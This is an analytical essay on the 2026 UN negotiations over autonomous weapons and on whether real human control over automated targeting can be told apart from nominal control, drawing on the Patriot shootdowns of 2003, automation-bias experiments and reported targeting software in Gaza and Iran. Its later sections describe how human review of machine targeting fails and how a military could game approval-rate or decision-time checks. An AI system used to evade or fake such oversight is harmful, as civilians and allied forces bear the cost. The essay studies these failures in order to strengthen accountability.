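"Context-appropriate" was removed next. The United States had long objected to the adjective and wanted the text to explain it instead. A separate paragraph on context partly did so. Campaigners did not regret every deletion of this kind, and Stop Killer Robots was content with the removal of a reference to an "appropriate" level of control.

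Many of the states that defended "human judgement and control" in 2026 had originally wanted different wording, and in September they were asked to compromise again. Sweden reminded the group that it and many others had started from "meaningful human control" and had accepted the longer formula as a compromise. Belgium made the same point, and Norway called the formula "already a major concession".

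### Moving the word "human"

In August the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September, the chair explained that a number of delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The United States, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Australia supported the change. More than a dozen delegations, including Germany, Spain, Canada, South Africa, Egypt, Pakistan and Norway, said they preferred the old order.

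China disagreed with the United States here. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, China thought human control should be the core of the provision and was willing to go back to the original formula. Russia did not object to human control either, as long as each state could choose the form of control.

The two phrases support different arguments. If a treaty requires human control, a critic can argue that some person must be able to affect what the weapon does. If it requires control and, separately, human judgement, a military could count a software boundary as the control and an officer's estimate before launch as the judgement, so nobody would need to be able to intervene afterwards. Israel had disliked the old phrase because it led readers to expect a person watching throughout, so both sides understood the effect of the change.

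In return, the chair offered a new second sentence, which stated that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. In den Bosch called the two sentences a package deal. Spain, Italy and Canada preferred the earlier wording but said they could accept the new order if the second sentence stayed.

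Few supporters of a control requirement objected to indirect control itself, and Switzerland, Sweden and Bulgaria could all accept it. They objected to the condition that followed. Pakistan's delegate called this a question of grammar with large consequences, because a clause that begins with "provided" sets a sufficient condition. A state that made the determination in good faith would have satisfied the paragraph, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon later. New Zealand shared this concern and wanted the use to be "carried out in compliance", so that the duty would continue after the determination. Switzerland insisted that a prior assessment alone is not sufficient.

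The United States and Israel objected that the same clause required too much, since they did not think the law requires a specific determination for each use. Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and several others supported Ireland's wording instead, which would require people to remain able to act on their judgement. The difference matters most for long searches. On Pakistan's reading of the chair's sentence, a commander could make a careful estimate at dawn, launch a munition with no data link and let it search for targets until dusk. Ireland's version would not allow that if the law required a new judgement at noon.

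### A list without a verb

Under the December text, states "should" ensure control through five listed measures. That is weak language for a treaty, but it does call on states to act. In August the chair replaced it with a descriptive statement that the exercise of control and human judgement includes certain measures. The chair told the group that the new paragraphs deliberately avoided words such as "must" and "should". States still disagreed about whether the text should set out what control and human judgement require or what compliance with IHL requires, and the chair hoped to settle this by linking the measures to both.

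Delegations disagreed on whether leaving out the verbs made the text stronger or weaker. Turkey welcomed the list of measures as illustrative, but it thought the neighbouring paragraph about the factors that shape control in a given context now read as an unconditional description, and it asked for "should" to be restored there. Egypt thought the list was weak because it obliged nobody. Norway called the list's opening words "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan said, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either"; it wanted the measures to be mandatory but would accept text that did not specify.

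Negotiators often reach agreement through ambiguous wording, which leaves the disagreement to whoever has to apply the text. Suppose a navy limits the types of target its weapon may attack but fits no means of switching it off. Under the December wording, it has neglected something it should do, and another state could ask why. Under the August wording, the navy could reply that the listed measures were only examples, as South Korea, Israel and Finland understood them to be. Ireland and Belgium would cite the same sentence to argue that the measures were compulsory.

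The list also got shorter. The chair removed the limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, explaining that there was no consensus on whether the text needed it alongside a limit on the scale of the operation. Russia and Turkey welcomed this, but so did Germany, Denmark, Spain, Italy, Czechia and South Korea. Most of their reasons were practical. Czechia pointed out that a system may have to engage many incoming threats in a very short time. Turkey argued that no sensible number could be set in advance for several platforms working together. Italy feared that a cap would lead to more systems, presumably because an army could buy a second launcher to get around the limit on the first.

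Czechia's example supports exempting missile defence, but it gives little reason to drop the cap for weapons that attack vehicles, where a pause after the first few strikes does much less harm. Without the cap, a launcher could keep attacking lorries until its time limit expired, and nobody would have to review the results and reauthorise it. Egypt called the cap one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable" safeguards in the text, but it was describing what the cap could have become, because the draft never specified a number.

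The negotiating text lost its restriction on targets in stages. The ICRC traces the restriction to the May 2025 version, which limited the weapons to military objectives by nature. The December version used the vaguer term "military objects", and by July 2026 the restriction was gone. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots asked the September session to restore it. Without it, an army may program a munition to attack a model of civilian lorry that enemy troops have taken over, as long as the army believes the attack meets the existing rules on distinction and proportionality.

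### The paragraph that lost to its own verb

The December text stated that countries "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair also removed this paragraph from the revised draft report circulated on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair reasoned that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. The chair left the matter to possible future negotiations.

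Austria and Brazil both regretted the loss of the paragraph. A rule on use applies only when somebody uses the weapon, so without the paragraph nothing in the elements would prohibit a government from stockpiling weapons that its own lawyers expected to forbid. Other law might, but states have not all joined the same treaties.

Even so, the Thursday draft was well received. South Korea said the group was "actually there", and France and Canada said they could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a possible compromise but also the minimum basis for moving forward, and warned that diluting it further would put the whole package at risk. Brazil called more wholesale deletions "untenable". The chair reminded delegates that there were 128 parties and a day and a half left.

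### The last day

On Friday 4 September the chair read the group's understanding of the characterisation into the record. Turkey then stated that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and the chair suspended the meeting. The United Nations transcript ends with the chair proposing to stop the clock and reconvene at 7:30 p.m. in another room.

The main account of the closed-door talks is *The Washington Post*'s, published on 26 September and summarised by the Indian news agency IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been told to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The two delegations removed language requiring the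 weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and one that would have required humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions. Austria's public statement the following week broadly supports the Post's account. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference.

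Human Rights Watch, which IANS also cites, listed further cuts. The adopted report no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, or "explainability" and "traceability", which would have helped investigators work out why a weapon struck a particular person or object and who was responsible. It also narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to IHL.

One of the more important cuts was the July draft's call for targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC had asked states to keep this wording because it made human control meaningful. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This preserves some of what was cut, but a requirement to understand that a weapon is erratic does not oblige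 anyone to make it reliable before using it.

The reference to ethics probably had little legal force. But it had supporters outside the campaign, including India and Italy, and it was one of the few parts of the text that could have provided a basis for an argument from human dignity.

The provision on reviewing targets is harder to judge. None of the measures that states debated in public that week required a person to check each target. The closest was one under which a human would assess the legal obligations, taking account of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. If the Post meant this measure, it was already much weaker than a check before every strike, and an officer could have satisfied it before launch. Even so, without it, a force could send out a weapon under a proper chain of command, and only the existing rules on precautions would require anyone to have assessed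 how the weapon finds its targets.

The pressure came from more than two countries. On the Tuesday, Israel and Russia had openly asked to cut this measure down to its opening reference to the chain of command, and China wanted to delete most of what followed that reference. The United States wanted to replace it with an assessment of expected harm to civilians. The narrower legal framework had even more support. The United States took its proposed wording, the law "applicable in armed conflict", from the CCW's preamble, and South Korea, Britain, Canada, India and Australia supported it or could accept it. Norway thought it meant much the same as the chair's version. The chair used the American phrase, which is slightly broader than IHL, when summarising the adopted text. The closed session seems to have removed provisions that several governments had already opposed openly.

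### Progress or repetition

The chair called the result "monumental", with some justification. Five years earlier the group could not agree on any conclusions, but now Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel had joined a consensus on a report that links the lawful use of these weapons to control and human judgement. EJIL: Talk! described the report as a significant diplomatic breakthrough, though it criticised how the report characterised the weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final text did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That verdict was generous, since Human Rights Watch (2026) had warned states during the session that anything weaker than the draft text would undo that progress.

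Diplomats can also use the text, because a government that joined the consensus can't easily claim afterwards that human judgement has nothing to do with the law on autonomous weapons. The effort that opponents put into weakening the wording suggests that they expected it to matter.

The drafts nonetheless look a lot like the fight over definitions. Governments argued over single words, and each compromise became the starting point for the next one. "Context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful" and was later dropped, and then "human" was moved away from "control". Much of what survived was language the group had already agreed on, so three years of drafting added less than the length of the text suggests. The United States based its proposals on the group's 2019 report. India recalled that the 2023 report had been the first to list measures, and the chair described one of the revised paragraphs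 of September 2026 as "in essence" in line with that report.

The control wording was no quicker to settle than the definition. The group spent much of the same week on its characterisation of the weapon and its wording on control, and adopted both on the same evening, in the same report. Campaigners had proposed requiring human control partly to get around the deadlock over definitions, but in the CCW, at least, states ended up arguing about both at once.

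In the second dispute, the camps were less predictable than self-interest would suggest, since China was willing to restore the phrase that Britain wanted to change, and Denmark and Germany were content to lose the cap that Norway defended. The damage was also different, because a government that manipulates a definition exempts its own weapon and leaves the rule intact for everyone else, whereas one that weakens the duty of control in a body that works by consensus weakens it for every army. Careful militaries may still exercise more control than the text requires, but they can no longer cite it against those that exercise less.

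On balance, the record supports the sceptics about the wording, although states did reach some agreement, as the optimists had expected. States accepted that people must judge the use of these weapons, but they did not agree on what a person must be able to do once the weapon is in the air, which the control requirement was meant to settle.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

The GGE sent its report to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything the group had left open, and that the elements should now be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

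Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Sauer had counted 26 states in 2020, although those states were asking for negotiations in general rather than endorsing a particular text.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, describes the week in detail. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a more ambitious plan to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative words of the protocol proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text in diplomatic drafting.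 "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A sentence on the protocol's purpose now limited it mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night the majority conceded more. It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then gave up the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the draft on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors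 said its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both expressions were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The majority's 2028 deadline had been for a protocol, so it lost most of its force when the protocol was dropped.

According to AFP's headline, the same countries were opening a path towards a pact, while according to Løvold's, two of them were blocking one. The verb alone doesn't settle which headline is right. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and five years later there was a convention. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, whereas the CCW parties have not decided whether their instrument will be binding or prohibit anything, and any one of them can block either outcome.

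Løvold concludes that states that want legal rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines in the 1990s. There they could restore the cap on engagements, or put "human" back in front of "control", without Russia's agreement. They would need more support than they have shown so far. The landmine conference could decide matters by a two-thirds majority, and 66 parties would fall well short of that if all 128 CCW parties took part. The United States and Russia could also decline to join any treaty that resulted.

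## Whether real control can be told apart from nominal control

Even if states wrote "human control" into a treaty outside the CCW, a military could comply on paper by giving an officer an approve button but not the time, information or authority to do anything except press it. That control would be nominal, because the officer could not change the outcome. A control requirement is harder to game than a definition only if somebody can tell real control from nominal control using the evidence an attack leaves behind.

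### The Patriot crews of 2003

Some of the best evidence comes from the Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew.

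The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, but the inquiry also found that the computer's criteria were too broad, that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

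An inspector visiting the battery the day before would have found trained operators who had the authority to hold fire and could have changed the outcome. But the operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace and were not in the habit of doubting the screen, and the inspector would not have learned either of these things from a chart of who had to approve what.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human step. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who later studied the crews for the US Army, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare.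 Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

A person with little real control over a weapon can still take the blame for what it does. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

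The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, so 18% of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. As a share of all coalition flights, the error rate was about 1 in 20,000, and a crew that knows only that figure has little reason to hesitate before firing.

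Hawley reports that for about 20 years American rules had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, without ever clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience the rule had little effect, because officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is only one psychologist's account, but it draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and doubts that even good training makes people reliable supervisors.

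The same may be true of air defence more widely. If the 2021 study *Meaning-less Human Control*, by Bode and Watts, is right that a reduced role for operators has become the norm there, a court can't test for real control by asking whether a crew did what crews usually do. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites Bode and Watts to show that some existing weapons work so fast that their human controllers feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

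### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it, so the crew had real control but its use made the outcome worse.

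The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

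Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge about AI seems to make people easier to sway. Some of the changes were corrections, so these rates measure influence rather than error.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Excluding the many trials in which the advice was right, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

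Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that, since the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. Both groups ignored correct advice in roughly 45% of trials. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible when the description is true, but an exaggerated claim about testing could weaken even a careful reviewer's scepticism.

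A less realistic experiment found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and asked them to recall how one of the images had been marked. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than chance.

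In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found almost no deference to software among 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. The cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Whether the software's on-screen labels were correct, incorrect or absent made no significant difference, even when the researchers blurred the footage.

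The results probably differ because of what people could check for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second, while the Australians were looking at the person they might shoot. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but an officer who sees only a name and the software's summary of the evidence seems closer to Holbrook's participants, and one with live video closer to the Australians.

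The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an actual targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

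This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust machines more than people. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch a machine's mistakes, because it compares their willingness to approve strikes, and officers who are wary of software can still miss its wrong proposals. The officers also weren't working through a long queue of targets during a war. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) claims that operational conditions "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experiments don't support such a general claim, but they do show that people can rubber-stamp a machine's proposals when they have little other information.

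### What is known about Gaza and Iran

Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, according to Kahn and colleagues. How carefully officers reviewed the recommendations is disputed. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quoted beneath Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

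The 20-second figure is an allegation from press reports in 2024, and the Israeli military denied the account. Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the problem may lie in the commanders' choice instead. A junior officer who follows the procedure faithfully will approve many doubtful targets if the commander has accepted a low confidence level.

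Staffing figures could test such claims. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the same list would take about 154 officers a month of eight-hour days. Some names may not have gone forward for a strike, so the real workload may have been smaller. But anyone who knew how many names went forward and how many people reviewed them could work out the most time the reviewers could have spent on each.

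Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. The system combines data from many sources to help find targets. It reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In an earlier trial, twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

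Neither account reports how long anyone spent reviewing a target in Iran or how many proposals reviewers rejected. Getting information faster could even leave people more time for judgement. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares the number of options a system generates with the time people need to assess them, but calls this ratio only a "possible" constraint on control.

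Shereshevsky is more worried about scale than about automation bias. A human team might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while software could propose fifty a day. Armies have often spared lawful targets because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Even if an officer reviewed each proposed target properly, the total destruction could be far greater than before, and nobody could tell from the records of individual approvals that anything had gone wrong.

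### What approval rates can reveal

In this invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10. Even if all 10 rejections are correct, 90 wrong targets pass. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of wrong proposals and rejections.

| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Rejections | Wrong targets that pass, at best | Wrong targets that pass if rejections are random |
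|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | About 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | About 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The reviewer approves 99% of proposals in the first three rows. That work could be flawless if the software makes few mistakes or nearly worthless if it makes many, and an outsider who knows only the approval rate can't tell which. This gets harder as software improves, because approval rates near 100% become normal. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

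Someone therefore has to estimate the error rate separately. Suppose independent analysts recheck a random sample of 100 proposals and find 10 wrong. The true rate is then probably between about 5% and 18%. Even at 5%, this reviewer must have approved at least 40 wrong targets, so the sample would be enough to expose the failure. Deciding which proposals were wrong is harder. Everyone could agree that the Tornado was friendly, but people may dispute for years whether a dead man belonged to an armed group.

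The last row shows how an army could game the test. If it knows that inspectors expect about 100 rejections, it can order its staff to reject 100 proposals, and 90 wrong ones may still be approved. Decision times can be gamed too, since an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A quick decision may also reflect real control if colleagues spent days checking the target beforehand, as they had for Ekelhof's F-16 pilot.

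A better test would be for a military to add 50 proposals it knows to be wrong to an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. It could also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the software's, as Horowitz and Kahn did, and record how often they then change their minds. Neither method proves that the same people would be as careful in a war, but a reviewer who is present without really checking the proposals would find both much harder to pass.

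### The records an investigator would need

*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* divides meaningful control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene, each of which would leave different records. To judge the reviewer's understanding, an investigator would need to know what the reviewer saw, including any evidence against the target, and what the reviewer knew about the software's error rate. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such software structures a decision before a human is involved, so the investigator would also need the data the software left out.

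To judge whether there was enough time, the investigator would need to know when the proposal arrived, when someone opened it, when someone approved it and how many others were waiting. The capacity to intervene is the easiest to fake. A reject button proves little if a superior routinely reverses rejections or punishes the officers who make them, so the records should show what happened to rejected targets. For an autonomous munition, they should also show whether anyone could still contact it after launch.

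Asking the reviewers is a poor way to tell whether their control is real. The Australian cadets were confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no one who was advised by a robot reported following it blindly, but people may not notice that a machine has swayed them.

A court would use these records differently from a statistician. Under the "reasonable military commander" standard, one mistaken approval doesn't show that an officer broke the law. Hundreds of approvals made too fast for the officer to read what was being approved would be stronger evidence, and would implicate whoever set the pace as much as the officer.

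Nearly all of this evidence belongs to the military that carried out the attack, or to its software supplier. Outsiders have only the wreckage, witnesses and perhaps satellite images.

The Tornado inquiry got further because the dead were allies. American investigators shared information with the British board, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Civilians in enemy territory could expect much less help from the force that had bombed them.

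Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who learned which flight paths the Patriot treats as hostile could avoid them, and records of why an officer approved a target might identify an informant. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that opponents can feed false data to autonomous systems or manipulate their behaviour, which would be easier for opponents who knew how the systems worked. The Defense Science Board published only a summary and classified the full report. But secrecy also protects governments from embarrassment and lawsuits. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by the think tank cep, lists "political resistance to accountability" among the forces that undermine oversight and calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

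A government could publish its approval rate, its typical review time and the results of tests with planted errors without revealing any target profiles. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with a neutral body after each operation. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but a court that later obtained the logs could use it to check whether anyone had altered them since. The court would still depend on the government to hand over the logs and to have recorded them truthfully.

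### What a military can do without outside inspection

A state that rejects inspection can reply that its own weapons reviews and training already do much of what inspectors would do. It has the logs, the security clearances and a strong interest in not shooting down its own aircraft. The West Point results suggest that training might help. The think tank CIGI, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, also puts much of its emphasis on steps a military can take itself, such as giving reviewers enough training, time and authority to question recommendations.

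The Patriot record partly supports this reply, since neither the official British and American inquiries nor the changes the US Army made afterwards required a foreign inspector. The inquiries were frank about their own side's failures. Hawley reports that the Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications.

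National standards have the same wording problem as the treaty drafts. *The Cove*, an Australian Army publication, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A military could turn such phrases into measurable standards, for example by requiring reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors before they may approve real targets. Without such a test, "appropriate" can mean as little as "positive human control" did. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that this could happen gradually, as states accept less human judgement and the standard of civilian protection falls.

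An army may also know about a problem and not fix it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the Army to be cautious about the Patriot's automatic mode, without success. The Army then reduced the experience and training of its crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". After the shootdowns, a specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. In 2017, Hawley judged that crews were still getting too little training for such a complex job.
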